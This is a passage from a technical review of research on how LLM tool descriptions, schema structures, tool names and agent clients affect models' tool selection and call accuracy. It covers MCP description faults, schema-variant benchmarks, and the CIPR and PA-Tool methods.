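| | Confusing indication of when to use it | 1,583 |
| Completeness | No description of the result | 3,093 |
| | No description of an argument | 1,285 |
| | Missing side effects | 773 |
| | No type for an argument | 14 |
| Conciseness | Irrelevant details | 2,904 |
| | Too many technical terms | 467 |
| | Useless qualifiers | 324 |
| | Repeated description of the function | 154 |

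Wang and colleagues emphasize repeated names most, reporting them in 73% of the servers. This makes the problem sound worse than it is. A generic name such as `read_file` is sensible for a single server, and it causes confusion only when a client that doesn't add prefixes also connects to another server using the same name.

It is more serious if the schema misdescribes what an argument means, because the model has no way to notice the error. Suppose the bookshop's schema describes `copies` as the number of books, but the code treats it as the number of boxes of ten. A model that follows the description will order 20 books for a customer who wanted two.

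The counts are approximate because a small and now old model did the sorting. The servers date from MCP's first months, so the average may have improved since. Wang and colleagues attribute the faults to developers writing the code first and the description last, a habit that predates MCP.

### What a faulty description costs

To measure the effect of these faults, Wang and colleagues varied only the descriptions of ten types of server. For each group of faults, they compared a description that handled that aspect well with one that handled it badly, and tried to keep everything else the same. They replaced the tools' names with random identifiers so the model couldn't use the names as clues. Each server type received 100 requests at ten levels of detail, from "Read file." to a request with the full path and the reason for it. GPT-4o-mini made the choices, in a new session for each request.

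The next table gives the percentage of requests for which the model chose the tool. The last two columns give the difference in percentage points separately for the three least detailed and the three most detailed levels of request.

| Aspect | Done well | Done badly | Difference | Brief requests | Detailed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | 17.8% | 6.2% | 11.6 | 14.2 | 9.5 |
| Accuracy | 15.9% | 7.1% | 8.8 | 6.3 | 10.0 |
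| Completeness | 14.3% | 8.4% | 5.9 | 3.6 | 8.3 |
| Conciseness | 10.6% | 9.1% | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

A poor description of a tool's purpose and when to use it lowered the tool's selection rate by 11.6 points, or about two thirds. An inaccurate description lowered it by 8.8 points. A clear statement of purpose mattered most when the user's request was brief, presumably because the model had little else to match. When requests were detailed, information about arguments and results became more useful.

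The model never saw the code, so it couldn't have known which description was true. The accuracy figure probably reflects a preference for descriptions that were precise about arguments and limits. A precise but false description might have done just as well, since the experiments on advertising suggest that models are easy to mislead in this way. The figure also measures only how often the model chose a tool, not whether it called the tool correctly.

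The same limits apply to a second test, which used ten groups of five real servers, with all five in a group doing the same job. Wang and colleagues corrected the description of only one server in each group. GPT-4o-mini chose the corrected server for 72% of requests, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. Its share ranged from 65% for location services to 81% for file systems. This gives developers a good reason to write better descriptions, though it doesn't show how much better descriptions improve users' results.

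Adding information about a function doesn't always change what a model does. None of BFCL's 128 function descriptions mentions that a call deletes, sends or pays for something. Kovalenko and Redchych added this information using MCP's optional annotations, which can mark a tool as read-only, destructive or safe to repeat. They tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and seven small open models, without telling them to use the annotations. Accuracy didn't change measurably for any of them. Unrequested destructive calls fell slightly for three models and rose for five. Larger models might have used the annotations better, and these models might have too if they had been told to use them.

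All this limits what a common format can achieve. Every server in Wang and colleagues' collection was built for MCP, which accepts "Buys a book" as the description of a tool that charges a card immediately. MCP could reject any tool that lacks a description of its result or a type and description for each argument. That would catch three of the 18 kinds of fault, which make up 4,392 of the 31,399 cases in the table, or about 14%, but some developers would then fill the required fields with something useless. Most of the other faults are in existing text, and finding them requires comparing that text with what the tool does.

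## Does a model do equally well when the same plugin is described differently?

Two correct schemas for the same plugin can look very different, like those of the two bookshop servers compared earlier. A model that relied only on what the plugin does would succeed equally often with either. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do so in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, using a program that rewrites schemas while keeping the tasks fixed. Each rewrite is a schema variant, a different tool schema that gives access to exactly the same actions.

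The experiment tested eleven models on 2,748 tasks, with 32 schema variants for nine of the models and 13 for the other two. Success rates ranged from zero to 97%. Some of that range may reflect differences between models, but Gemma-4-12B alone fell from 79% with the original schema to zero with one variant.

### One change to an order, four ways

Suppose the bookshop has a tool for changing an order. Here is its schema, slightly shortened.

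```json
{
  "name": "modify_order",
  "description": "Change an order that has not left the shop.",
  "parameters": {
    "order":    {"type": "string"},
    "copies":   {"type": "integer"},
    "delivery": {"type": "string", "enum": ["post", "collect"]}
  },
  "required": ["order", "copies", "delivery"]
}
```

A user wants three copies in order 5521, sent by post. These are the calls the model has to write under the original schema and under three variants of the kind Liu and colleagues built.

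```text
Original: one tool per action
  modify_order(order="5521", copies=3, delivery="post")

Merged: one tool for the whole shop
  bookshop(operation="modify_order",
           modify_order::order="5521",
           modify_order::copies=3,
           modify_order::delivery="post")

Split: one tool per delivery method
  modify_order_delivery_post(order="5521", copies=3)

Transaction: one action spread over five calls
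  begin_modify_order()                             -> txn_id: "t81"
  set_modify_order_order(txn_id="t81", order="5521")
  set_modify_order_copies(txn_id="t81", copies=3)
  set_modify_order_delivery(txn_id="t81", delivery="post")
  commit_modify_order(txn_id="t81")                -> order changed
```

The shop makes the same change to the order each time. An adapter converts whatever the model wrote into the original action, so the service doesn't change.

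Liu and colleagues used twelve simulated services, including a thermostat, a calendar and a car's cabin controls, with 168 actions in all. Each task is a single request of about 80 words, padded with irrelevant remarks, that needs between one and six actions. The model passes only if it carries out all the required actions and no others. If a call doesn't fit the schema, the model gets an error and can try again.

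All the variants come from nine kinds of change, which the researchers call operators. The right-hand column gives the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

| Operator | What would happen to `modify_order` | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | The original schema | 77% |
| Rename | It becomes `shop_modify_order` | 70% |
| Nest arguments | Its arguments move inside an `options` object | 77% |
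| Reorder arguments | `delivery` comes first | 78% |
| Remove descriptions | Only names and types remain | 78% |
| Merge | It becomes an option of one tool for the whole shop | 36% |
| Split | It becomes one tool per delivery method | 76% |
| Transaction | The model opens a change, writes each argument, then confirms | 28% |
| Reference resolution | The model searches for the order first and passes on the handle it gets back | 77% |
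| Schema discovery | The model has to request the list of actions and arguments first | 7% |

Removing descriptions, renaming, nesting and reordering are surface changes, because each action is still one call to its own tool. The other five changes are structural and affect which tool performs an action or how many calls it takes.

### Surface changes

Nesting the arguments, reordering them or removing the descriptions changed each of the nine fully tested models' scores by at most 4 points. The drop to 70% for renaming in the table is mostly because that variant also showed the model all 168 tools at once. Qwen3-4B scored 71% with the same long list and plain names. So an MCP client that adds a prefix to tell two `search` tools apart probably does no harm.

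Replacing a tool's name with a meaningless one such as `fn_40b2` lowered most models' scores by no more than 3 points when the description was kept, but Qwen2.5-7B fell from 54% to 27%. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) proposes the opposite for small models, which is to give each tool the name the model would most naturally produce. Names and descriptions seem to be substitutes, and a model can usually manage with one of them.

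This is consistent with the experiments on advertising. In these tasks, only one tool could perform each action, and the model had to use tools to succeed. Faghih and colleagues could sway models with a sentence of praise because a second tool would have worked equally well. Wording also has more influence when the model can answer without any tool. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), Phi-4 called a tool in 45% to 92% of its attempts at graph problems, depending on which of three descriptions the tool was given.

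### Structural changes

Merging all of a service's actions into one tool lowered scores much more, by a median of 17 points across the nine fully tested models. The drop varied widely by model. Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 77% to 7%, while Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.5-27B each lost one point.

The newer models were more sensitive to the description than that suggests. The merged tool above gives each argument a prefix showing which action it belongs to. Another version has an `operation` field and a single `arguments` object that all the actions share, and with it all four Qwen3.5 models lost between 58 and 64 points. In the example that Liu and colleagues print, the shared object lists every action's arguments without showing which ones go together. Part of this loss may therefore come from missing information, in which case the two schemas offer the same actions but don't describe them equally well.

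Performance also depends on which actions share a tool. Llama-3.1-8B solved 60% of the tasks when it had twelve merged tools that each covered one service, but only 14% when the same actions were shuffled at random among twelve tools. In 16 of 18 comparisons, sets of merged tools that mixed three argument structures did worse than the average of the sets that used only one. A client whose plugins come from many developers is likely to end up with such a mixture.

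Most of the older models did poorly on the multi-call procedures. Six of the seven scored between 3% and 29% when they had to look up the actions first (schema discovery). The two newer open models tested on every variant, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scored 75% to 84% on transactions and schema discovery. Models that could handle reference resolution, which also requires extra calls, did at least as well with it as with the original schema, so extra calls aren't harmful in themselves.

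For the two models that Liu and colleagues reached through an API, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, the best and worst of the 13 variants were 32 points apart. Liu and colleagues call both models closed, but the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash are public, according to DataNorth's *Z.ai releases GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026). More importantly, neither is a current flagship. Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026) describes Luna as the lower tier, beneath Sol and Astra. I would expect the strongest models to vary less, because the newer Qwen models did much better than the older ones, but Liu and colleagues did not measure this.

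### Right action, wrong call

A program sorted the failures into seven types. Four leave visible traces: the model loops until it runs out of turns, mishandles a transaction, can't recover from a rejected call, or sends a call to the wrong merged tool. The other three produce no error, because the model only does too little, does too much, or takes the right actions with the wrong values.

Different models tend to fail in the same way under each structural change. With merged tools, the typical model tries to call `modify_order`, which is now only an option inside `bookshop`, and gets stuck when the client rejects the call. In transactions, it loses track of the handle or never confirms. With schema discovery, it mostly passes wrong arguments without triggering an error. This is the worst of the three for a user, because nobody has a reason to check an order for the wrong number of copies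 if the shop accepts it.

Liu and colleagues then reran the tests and executed every call whose meaning was clear, even if it broke the schema's rules. Qwen3-30B-A3B gained 69 points with the fully merged schema, nearly everything it had lost, so almost all of that loss came from calls that were clear but invalid. A tolerant adapter that accepts `modify_order` as a tool name would have recovered those points. The newer Qwen models gained almost nothing because they made hardly any mistakes of this kind.

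The labels are rough. When three language models relabelled a sample of 150 failures without seeing the program's labels, they agreed with the program in 77% of the cases where a comparison was possible.

### The same rewrites on existing benchmarks

Several of the variants resemble designs in real use. Server B from the section on MCP was a merged tool, and a client that searches for tools and loads their schemas on demand requires the model to do something like schema discovery. Some variants are deliberately awkward and unrealistic, such as the bookshop that needs five calls to change an order.

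Liu and colleagues also rewrote the tools in four existing benchmarks: BFCL, MCP-Atlas (89 tasks), τ²-bench (simulated customer service) and AutomationBench (tools from the automation company Zapier). The table shows how many points Qwen3.5-27B gained or lost.

| | τ²-bench retail | BFCL | AutomationBench | MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 47 | 73 | 53 | 54 |
| Fully merged | −30 | −67 | −44 | −26 |
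| One merged tool per group of actions | −10 | −41 | −29 | −40 |
| Fully split | +3 | −1 | −7 | −6 |
| Descriptions removed | +5 | −23 | −11 | −7 |
| Arguments reordered | −5 | −1 | −1 | −5 |
| Transaction | −10 | −3 | −4 | +1 |

The differences were smaller on a fifth set, the airline tasks in τ²-bench, but that set has only 50 tasks, too few to detect them reliably. On the other sets, the order of severity is mostly the same as before. Descriptions do matter on BFCL, whose tools rely on them more.

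The losses from merging are strikingly large, given that the same model lost only one point when the simulated services merged their tools. The most likely reason is that the researchers handled mistakes differently. On the simulated services, a model that wrote a bad call got an error message and could correct itself. On the benchmarks, their software dropped the call without telling the model. If that explains the gap, a good error message helps more than a good schema, at least for a capable model. MCP doesn't guarantee that the model will get an error message in this situation, because a client may withhold the error for an unknown tool.

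### Trying a schema out before publishing it

A developer can compare two candidate schemas without running thousands of tasks. Liu and colleagues ranked variants using about 100 tasks per variant, and that ranking correlated 0.81 with the ranking from all 2,748 tasks, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation was 0.72 with 36 tasks and 0.92 with 800.

They also looked for a shortcut that needs no real tasks. One method generated simple instructions from the schema and counted how often the model followed the calling rules. Another measured the probability the model assigned to the correct calls. These reached only 0.57 and 0.52. Qwen3-4B, for example, followed the transaction procedure on 97% of the isolated instructions but solved only 28% of the tasks.

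So the bookshop's developers should collect a hundred typical customer requests and test with those. But the results apply only to the model they test, and a public MCP server has to serve clients that run many different models. A schema that works well with Llama-3.1-8B may work very badly with Gemma-4-12B.

### Instructions and training

Liu and colleagues tried several ways to help Qwen3-4B cope with the variants. The simplest was to add a short instruction explaining the variant's calling rules. For schema discovery, the instruction was to fetch the available actions and argument names first and not to guess.

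The training runs used 2,000 requests, with either the original schema only or a mixture of seven variants. The mixture included all the structural variants in this table.

| Percentage of tasks solved | Original | Merged | Transaction | Schema discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 77 | 36 | 28 | 7 |
| With a short instruction | – | 64 | 34 | 52 |
| Imitation, original schema | 79 | 47 | 18 | 2 |
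| Imitation, seven variants | 69 | 70 | 51 | 74 |
| Reinforcement learning, original schema | 82 | 47 | 30 | 13 |
| Reinforcement learning, seven variants | 81 | 79 | 62 | 75 |

The instruction raised schema discovery from 7% to 52% without any training, but it helped with only two variants and hardly changed the others. On other models, the same instruction for schema discovery either added about 45 percentage points or did almost nothing, depending on whether the model followed it. A developer can write such an instruction in a minute, and an MCP server can include it in the guidance it sends when a client connects.

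Another remedy forced the model's first call to match the schema. This raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's score from 7% to 74% with merged tools but lowered Qwen3-4B's score on transactions by 11 points.

More training on the original schema barely helped with the hard variants, and after imitation training Qwen3-4B did worse on two of them. Training on the variants themselves fixed the problem. Imitation training on the mixture lowered success with the original schema from 77% to 69%, but reinforcement learning avoided this drop. Reinforcement learning depended on the simulated services rejecting bad calls. In one set of runs that trained only on transactions, success with schema discovery rose to 49% when the services rejected such calls and stayed at 8% when they executed them without returning an error.

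The gains were largely limited to changes like those in the training data. In a separate test of training by imitation, the model's scores rose by an average of 14.6 points on changes in the training data and 8.8 on new combinations of them, but fell by 2.4 on kinds of change it had never practised. On the existing benchmarks, reinforcement learning on the mixture added 3 points for the variants in the training data and 0.3 for the rest. Qwen3-4B had learned several more formats, but not how to work from an unfamiliar schema. A larger model might do better at that, but these experiments used only one small model.

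### How finely to divide a plugin

So merging everything into one tool is usually a mistake, but that doesn't mean every action needs its own. Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark*, built MCP servers for nine fields, such as smart homes, farming and warehouses, and offered each at four levels of detail. They ran nine models small enough for a local machine on 81 tasks, three times at every level, for 8,748 runs in all.

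| Tools offered | Tasks completed | Arguments correct | Runs without any tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10, one per operation | 42% | 20% | 10.2% |
| 4, one per kind of task | 49% | 40% | 10.7% |
| 2, one to read and one to change things | 42% | 38% | 14.6% |
| 1 | 36% | 26% | 28.2% |

Eight of the nine models did best with four tools. With only one tool, models often gave a final answer without calling it.

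This seems to conflict with the schema-bias study, where grouping a dozen or more actions into three or four tools lowered every model's score, though only by a point or two for the newest. I think the results differ because the broader tools were made differently. Liu and colleagues merged tools mechanically, so the model still had to specify every original action, while Paschalides and colleagues designed new tools around the tasks. To secure a smart home for the night, a model needs eight calls with the finest tools and only three with the four broader ones. The broader tools also take easier arguments, such as "living room" and "night", while the finest tools require a device number such as "DV003", which the user never mentioned. That could account for much of the jump in correct arguments from 20% to 40%, and it has little to do with how many tools there are.

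Paschalides and colleagues also argue that interface design can outweigh model size, because a model with 3.2 billion parameters and the best interface beat a model with 20.9 billion and a worse interface. This comparison is weak evidence, because the small model also won by 61% to 44% when both had the four-tool interface, and the large model ended more than half of all its runs in errors. An xLAM-2 model also ended more than half of its runs in errors. It was the same size as the one that led on BFCL in the previous section, but here the researchers had compressed it heavily to fit the hardware.

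The effect was smaller in coding tests. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) gave three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, six sets of tools with similar capabilities for fixing software bugs. Each model solved about the same share of problems with all six, but reliability and token use changed. When Qwen3Coder-30B got separate tools for searching, viewing and editing files, the estimated chance that it would solve a problem nine times out of nine rose from 2.0% to 9.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's consistency improved by at most about 3 points. Letting models write Python cut their token use by 56.3%. However, five of the six sets included a general command line, so a model that struggled with a new tool could use that instead. A bookshop's customer has no such alternative if the shop's only tool is hard to use.

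### What MCP settles and what it leaves open

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardizes how servers send their schemas and how arguments are written. Its specification also recommends a fixed tool order, which removes one source of random variation, but it doesn't determine which of two shops comes first in the model's context.

Most surface differences remain because developers still choose the names and can nest and order arguments as they like. Models handle these differences well when only one tool fits the task, so a stricter rule would help little in that case.

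MCP leaves the structural differences open as well, and they are the costly ones. Even the five-call transaction would be valid.

The 2026 redesign makes the structure harder for weaker models in some respects. Carrying a `basket_id` from call to call is rather like the transactions that older models failed. The ban on revealing tools step by step may also hurt weaker models. In a small side experiment, Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B scored 8.8 points higher when it saw only the tools it could use at that moment. A client can still hide the unusable tools itself, but only if it knows which ones they are.

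A rule requiring one tool per action would have prevented Gemma-4-12B's worst failures, but it would also have ruled out the four-tool servers that suited most of the small models in MCP-GRANITE. The client may be a better place to make such choices, because it can tailor the structure to the model it is running. In their benchmark tests, Liu and colleagues used software between the client and the model to rewrite the schemas the model received and translate its calls back. They mostly used it to make schemas worse, but a client could use the same method to split a merged tool for a model that can't handle it. MCP would make this easier to build, because every server's tools arrive in the same notation.

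## Does training make a model depend on one tool format, and what helps without retraining?

Training can make a model depend on the tool names and routines it practised with. An extreme case is AgentLM-7B, an open model fine-tuned to imitate successful attempts at various tasks. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it uses two actions called `search` and `click`. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026) reports that renaming these to `find` and `press` reduced the model's average reward from 78.9 to 5.5, although the shop and the tasks were the same.

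Most models cope with new names far better than AgentLM did, as the schema variants in the previous section showed. AgentLM probably did so badly because it was trained in this shop with only these two names. Most developers of clients and plugins can't retrain the models they rely on, so they need to know how much of this dependence to expect and what else they can do about it.

### Two habits that earn the same reward

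Suppose a model is trained on bookshop tasks in which the ordering tool is always called `create_order`. It could learn to read the tool descriptions and pick the tool that places orders, or it could learn to write `create_order` whenever somebody wants a book. Both habits produce the same call, so they earn the same reward in reinforcement learning and match the example equally well in imitation learning. The training therefore doesn't favour reading the descriptions.

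Tests with new customers and new books won't reveal the shortcut either, as long as the tools stay the same. The shortcut fails when the shop renames the tool. If the shop keeps the name but changes what the tool does, the model may call it anyway and get a result that looks fine.

### Twelve tools for finding places

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a model on renamed and repurposed tools in a setting they call OpenAgent. Its twelve tools answer questions about places in Beijing. One finds a place's coordinates from its name, and another finds a phone number from the coordinates. A question can take up to six such steps. The researchers replaced the real names and phone numbers with random strings so that the model couldn't answer from memory. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 6,050 questions, once by imitation and once by reinforcement learning, then altered the tools and tested it on 880 other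 questions.

| Questions answered correctly (%) | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tools | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| `args` and `arguments` swapped | 31.8 | 81.6 | 92.4 |
| Random name for one tool | 22.4 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Familiar name, changed meaning | 20.8 | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| Everything moved to a medical setting | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |
| Order of steps reversed | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |

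The rows for random names and changed meanings are averages over three tools, which the researchers altered one at a time.

The swap changed the word that introduces the arguments in a call. Neither trained model's score fell by more than a point, whereas a model that had only memorised a template might have failed. Small differences in notation therefore seem fairly harmless, at least when the instructions state the new form.

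A random name such as `Tool_a2fb` lowered the imitation-trained model's score by 17 points and the other model's by about 5. Both models had more trouble when a tool's meaning changed. In one version, `calculate_distance_by_coords` kept its name but was now described as returning a fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai for testing connections, while a tool with an unfamiliar name did the real calculation. In one failure, the fixed distance appeared in a trained model's reasoning, but the model still called the old tool and gave the result as its answer. It had evidently read the description, so not every such failure comes from skipping it.

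Comparing the trained models with the untrained one gives a fairer idea of how much of this dependence came from training. With random names, the untrained model kept 76% of its original accuracy, the imitation-trained model 79%, and the model trained by reinforcement learning 94%. Imitation therefore left this weakness about the same. With changed meanings, the figures were 71%, 61% and 75% respectively, so here imitation made the model more dependent on names. Even so, both trained models answered far more questions than the untrained one under every change.

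Lv and colleagues also conclude that the imitation-trained model relied more on names as training went on, but their detailed results don't really support this. With random names, it kept 74% of its accuracy after 200 training steps and 79% after 800. The other model became more vulnerable to changed meanings, keeping 89% of its accuracy after 40 steps of reinforcement learning and 75% after 280.

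Reversing the steps hurt both models badly. They had needed a phone number to find a name, and now they needed the name to find the phone number. Both often followed the old order even though the descriptions gave the new one. Such a reversal actually changes what the tools do, and a plugin's developer might well make one in a new version.

The two models differed most in how they responded to errors. In one test, a tool returned a message saying that it was unavailable and naming a replacement. The model trained by reinforcement learning answered 89% of the questions, and the imitation-trained model answered 57%. The examples used for imitation contained only successful calls, and the resulting model sometimes carried on as if the error were a normal result. Helpful error messages are among the easiest things for a plugin author to provide, but a model like this often fails to use them.

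Better training examples can fix much of this. When Lv and colleagues altered 30% of the imitation examples, adding renamed tools, unexpected messages and tasks with no solution, one changed meaning reduced the model's accuracy by 4% instead of 50%. These results all come from one fairly small 2024 model, though the general pattern held when the researchers replaced the distance tool with a real mapping service and retrained the model.

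### The same weights in another client

A model also adapts to its client, which supplies the instructions around the tools, some tools of its own and the rules for calling them. In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a personal assistant model and tested it on Claw-Eval, a set of everyday tasks involving email, calendars and similar services. The model solved 59.6% of the tasks at least once in three attempts with a simple client that repeatedly prompts it to reason and call a tool, and 73.9% with the same weights in a client called ZeroClaw. The share it solved in all three attempts also rose, from 31.7% to 41.0%.

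These are absolute scores, so they depend on both the quality of the client and how well the training carried over. Separating the two requires comparing the trained and untrained models in the same client. *OPENFORGE RL* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with the same base model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, also on Claw-Eval. Before training, the model solved 39.8% of the tasks at least once in the simple client and 44.7% in ZeroClaw. ZeroClaw is apparently the better client for this model, which accounts for part of the improvement in Orchard.

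Training a model inside a real client is awkward because the client manages the conversation and doesn't expose much of it to the training software. Yu and colleagues put a small program between the client and the model that recorded every request and reply and turned them into training data, without any changes to the client. They used imitation followed by reinforcement learning to train one model in ZeroClaw alone and another in three clients, then measured how often each solved a task on a single attempt.

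| Trained in | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.5% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0% | 14.7% | 16.8% |
| All three clients | 48.5% | 20.9% | 32.5% |

The model was already much worse in the other two clients before training, so the middle row alone doesn't show that training in ZeroClaw hurt it there. Practice in ZeroClaw raised its scores in those clients by 3.3 and 4.6 points, though these gains are small and the researchers give no margins of error for them.

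Practice in all three clients helped far more. It added another 15.7 points in Codex and slightly raised even the ZeroClaw score. Most of what this model could learn about working in Codex evidently didn't come from practice in ZeroClaw.

How the plugins were presented may explain some of the difference. ZeroClaw let the researchers register each tool directly. OpenClaw and Codex didn't easily accept new tools, so the researchers described the same services in Agent Skill files instead. OpenClaw's prompts were also much longer. Either the format or the prompt length could have lowered the model's scores, and the experiment didn't separate their effects.

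### Teaching a model to choose by description

The schema-bias study found that the gains from varying the tools during training were largely limited to the kinds of changes seen in training. Tajdini and colleagues think this is because training still scores each version of the tools separately, so a model can learn a different shortcut for each version without learning that the versions are equivalent. Their method, Cross-Interface Policy Regularization (CIPR), directly compares the model's choices across versions.

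In the bookshop, CIPR would first replace the names with neutral ones. `create_order` becomes `function_01` and its arguments become `arg_01`, `arg_02` and `arg_03`, while the descriptions stay the same. The training software then makes a second list, renumbering and shuffling the tools and adding a worse copy of each. The ordering tool might be `function_42`, with a copy called `function_73` whose description marks it as deprecated. Because the software made the second list, it can correctly pair `function_42` with `function_01` and leave `function_73` unmatched.

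Suppose the model gives the ordering tool a 90% probability in the first list. In the second, it gives the same tool 60% and the deprecated copy 35%. CIPR adds a penalty for this disagreement, which pushes the second set of probabilities towards the first. (The measure of disagreement is the KL divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities.)

The full loss is the usual task loss plus two such penalties, each with its own weight. Both compare the model's choices of whether to call a tool and which one, but not the arguments it passes to the tool. The first takes a response the model has already written, changes the tool names throughout, and compares the probabilities at every point where the model makes such a choice. The second has the model write several new responses for each tool list and compares its average choices, since extra tools may be a good reason to think differently.

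The test used 2,501 single requests from BFCL, with changes that the model hadn't been trained on. Some changes added typing errors or lookalike tools. Others gave a familiar name to the more expensive of two equivalent tools. In one task, `religion.get_origin` cost 21 cents a call and `religion.get_origin_1` cost one cent, and the user asked for a cost-effective option. Here are two models' results without the changes and their average results with them.

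| Correct calls (%) | Qwen2.5-3B, original | Qwen2.5-3B, changed | Qwen3.5-4B, original | Qwen3.5-4B, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 63.7 | 33.9 | 84.2 | 73.9 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 73.3 | 40.6 | 84.8 | 76.4 |
| The same model with neutral names | 70.7 | 49.5 | 84.6 | 73.4 |
| Trained on varied lists | 74.0 | 54.2 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| CIPR | 74.9 | 56.1 | 85.0 | 80.7 |

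After ordinary reinforcement learning, the changes lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 32.7 points. With CIPR, they lowered it by 18.8 points, a little over two fifths less. For Qwen3.5-4B, the loss halved from 8.4 points to 4.2. Most of the improvement in both models came from neutral names and varied lists. The comparison between lists, the new part of the method, contributed 1.9 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 1.0 for Qwen3.5-4B.

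The newer model's loss is also not very alarming. With ordinary training, Qwen3.5-4B scored 84.2% on tasks with typing errors and lookalikes and 84.8% when the user asked for the cheaper or faster tool, so it lost almost nothing on either. Its average fell because it scored 60.2% on a third group of tasks, in which the user expressed no preference but the test still counted the more expensive or slower tool as wrong. A customer might agree with that scoring, but a model that picks either of two working tools hasn't clearly misunderstood anything.

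CIPR did not do as well in long conversations. On τ²-bench, the ordinarily trained Qwen3.5-4B scored higher than the CIPR version on the unchanged airline and retail tasks and on every group of changed ones. Each unchanged set has about 50 to 90 conversations, so some of these differences could be chance, but the results show no sign of an advantage for CIPR.

CIPR also doesn't stop the model from favoring tools with familiar names. The trained Qwen2.5-3B still needs an adapter that replaces the real names with neutral ones whenever the model runs. On tasks where the user asked for the cheaper or faster tool and the tools were in their original order, it scored 60.5% with the adapter and 28.7% without it.

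### Hiding the names from an ordinary model

An adapter of this kind doesn't require retraining, so a client could use it with any model. The client would show the model `function_01` in place of `create_order`, then restore the real name in the model's call. Clients already translate between MCP and each vendor's call format, and renaming adds little to that work.

For Qwen2.5-3B after ordinary training, the adapter raised accuracy on the changed tasks from 40.6% to 49.5% but lowered it by 2.6 points on the original ones. For Qwen3.5-4B, it lowered accuracy on both. The newer model already used the descriptions, so hiding the names mostly removed useful information.

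AgentLM benefited much more. With the adapter and no new training, it scored 75.7 in WebShop, close to its original 78.9. It is odd that meaningless names did so little damage when the synonyms `find` and `press` did severe damage. Perhaps the synonyms were close enough to the original names to trigger the routine the model had learned, while the code names made it consult the list. Nobody has tested this explanation.

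A client developer should therefore test neutral names on their model before adopting them. Neutral names are most promising for a model trained heavily on a few fixed tools, or for a plugin whose names are misleading. When Tajdini and colleagues swapped AgentLM's names so that each suggested the other action, the model's reward fell to zero and stayed there after CIPR training unless the adapter hid the names.

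### Letting the model choose the names

*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* takes almost the opposite approach. Its method, PA-Tool, gives each tool a name that the model would be likely to generate itself. Small models often call tools that don't exist, using sensible names. If the model keeps writing `order_book` when the schema contains `create_order`, the client can rename the tool `order_book`.

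PA-Tool gives the model only a tool's description and prompts it 32 times for a name, with some randomness so that the answers vary. It then looks for the answer that the largest number of other answers closely resemble. The idea comes from research on detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, where very similar answers across repeated attempts suggest that it was.

We can do the calculation for the bookshop's ordering tool with five answers instead of 32. Two names are neighbours if the number of single-character edits (insertions, deletions or replacements) needed to turn one into the other is at most 0.2 times the length of the longest name. The longest name here has 12 characters, so the limit is 0.2 × 12 = 2.4, and neighbours can differ by at most two edits.

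| Candidate | Length | Neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `order_book` | 10 | `order_books` (1 edit), `order_a_book` (2 edits) | 2 |
| `order_books` | 11 | `order_book` (1 edit) | 1 |
| `order_a_book` | 12 | `order_book` (2 edits) | 1 |
| `book_order` | 10 | none | 0 |
| `buy_book` | 8 | none | 0 |

PA-Tool picks `order_book`. `order_books` and `order_a_book` are three edits apart, so they don't count as neighbours. If two names had tied, PA-Tool would have picked the one closer to the name the model generates with randomness turned off. It repeats the procedure for every argument and stores the results in a dictionary, which the client uses to translate calls back. If two tools end up with the same name, a priority rule determines which one keeps it.

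The method compares only spelling, so `buy_book` gets no support from `order_book`, although a person would consider them nearly the same. A name that the model gives several times gets a high score, because identical answers also count as neighbours.

The tests used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. These are some of the largest gains, along with one small gain and one loss.

| Task | Model | Original names | PA-Tool |
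|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise that no tool fits | Llama-3.2-3B | 43.6% | 60.6% |
| Choose several tools | Llama-3.1-8B | 78.7% | 88.3% |
| Choose one tool from RoTBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 68.6% |
| Identify the right arguments | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.1% | 18.1% |
| Choose several tools | Qwen2.5-3B | 75.1% | 72.6% |

Calls to invented tools fell by 80%, and other types of error fell by 19% to 24%. The model also became much better at recognising when no tool fits, which makes sense if it had previously been inventing tools in those cases.

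Renaming the tools by hand led to the same loss as PA-Tool in the last row. Qwen2.5-3B also scored 72.6% with names written by two software engineers. On other tasks, PA-Tool's names sometimes worked better than the engineers'. When Llama-3.2-3B had to choose between similar tools, it scored 65.7% with PA-Tool's names and 58.6% with the engineers'.

The calculation with neighbours may be unnecessarily elaborate. A simpler version picked the exact name the model generated most often. It beat PA-Tool in eight of the 16 combinations of model and task on MetaTool, the larger of the two benchmarks. Most of the benefit seems to come from generating names repeatedly and using a popular one.

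All four models date from 2024, and current models will probably gain less from more familiar names. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the four, was unusually sensitive to meaningless names in the schema-bias study. The newer Qwen3.5-4B lost only 2.2 points on the original BFCL tasks when the CIPR adapter hid every tool and argument name. A model that can do almost entirely without names won't gain much from slightly more familiar ones.

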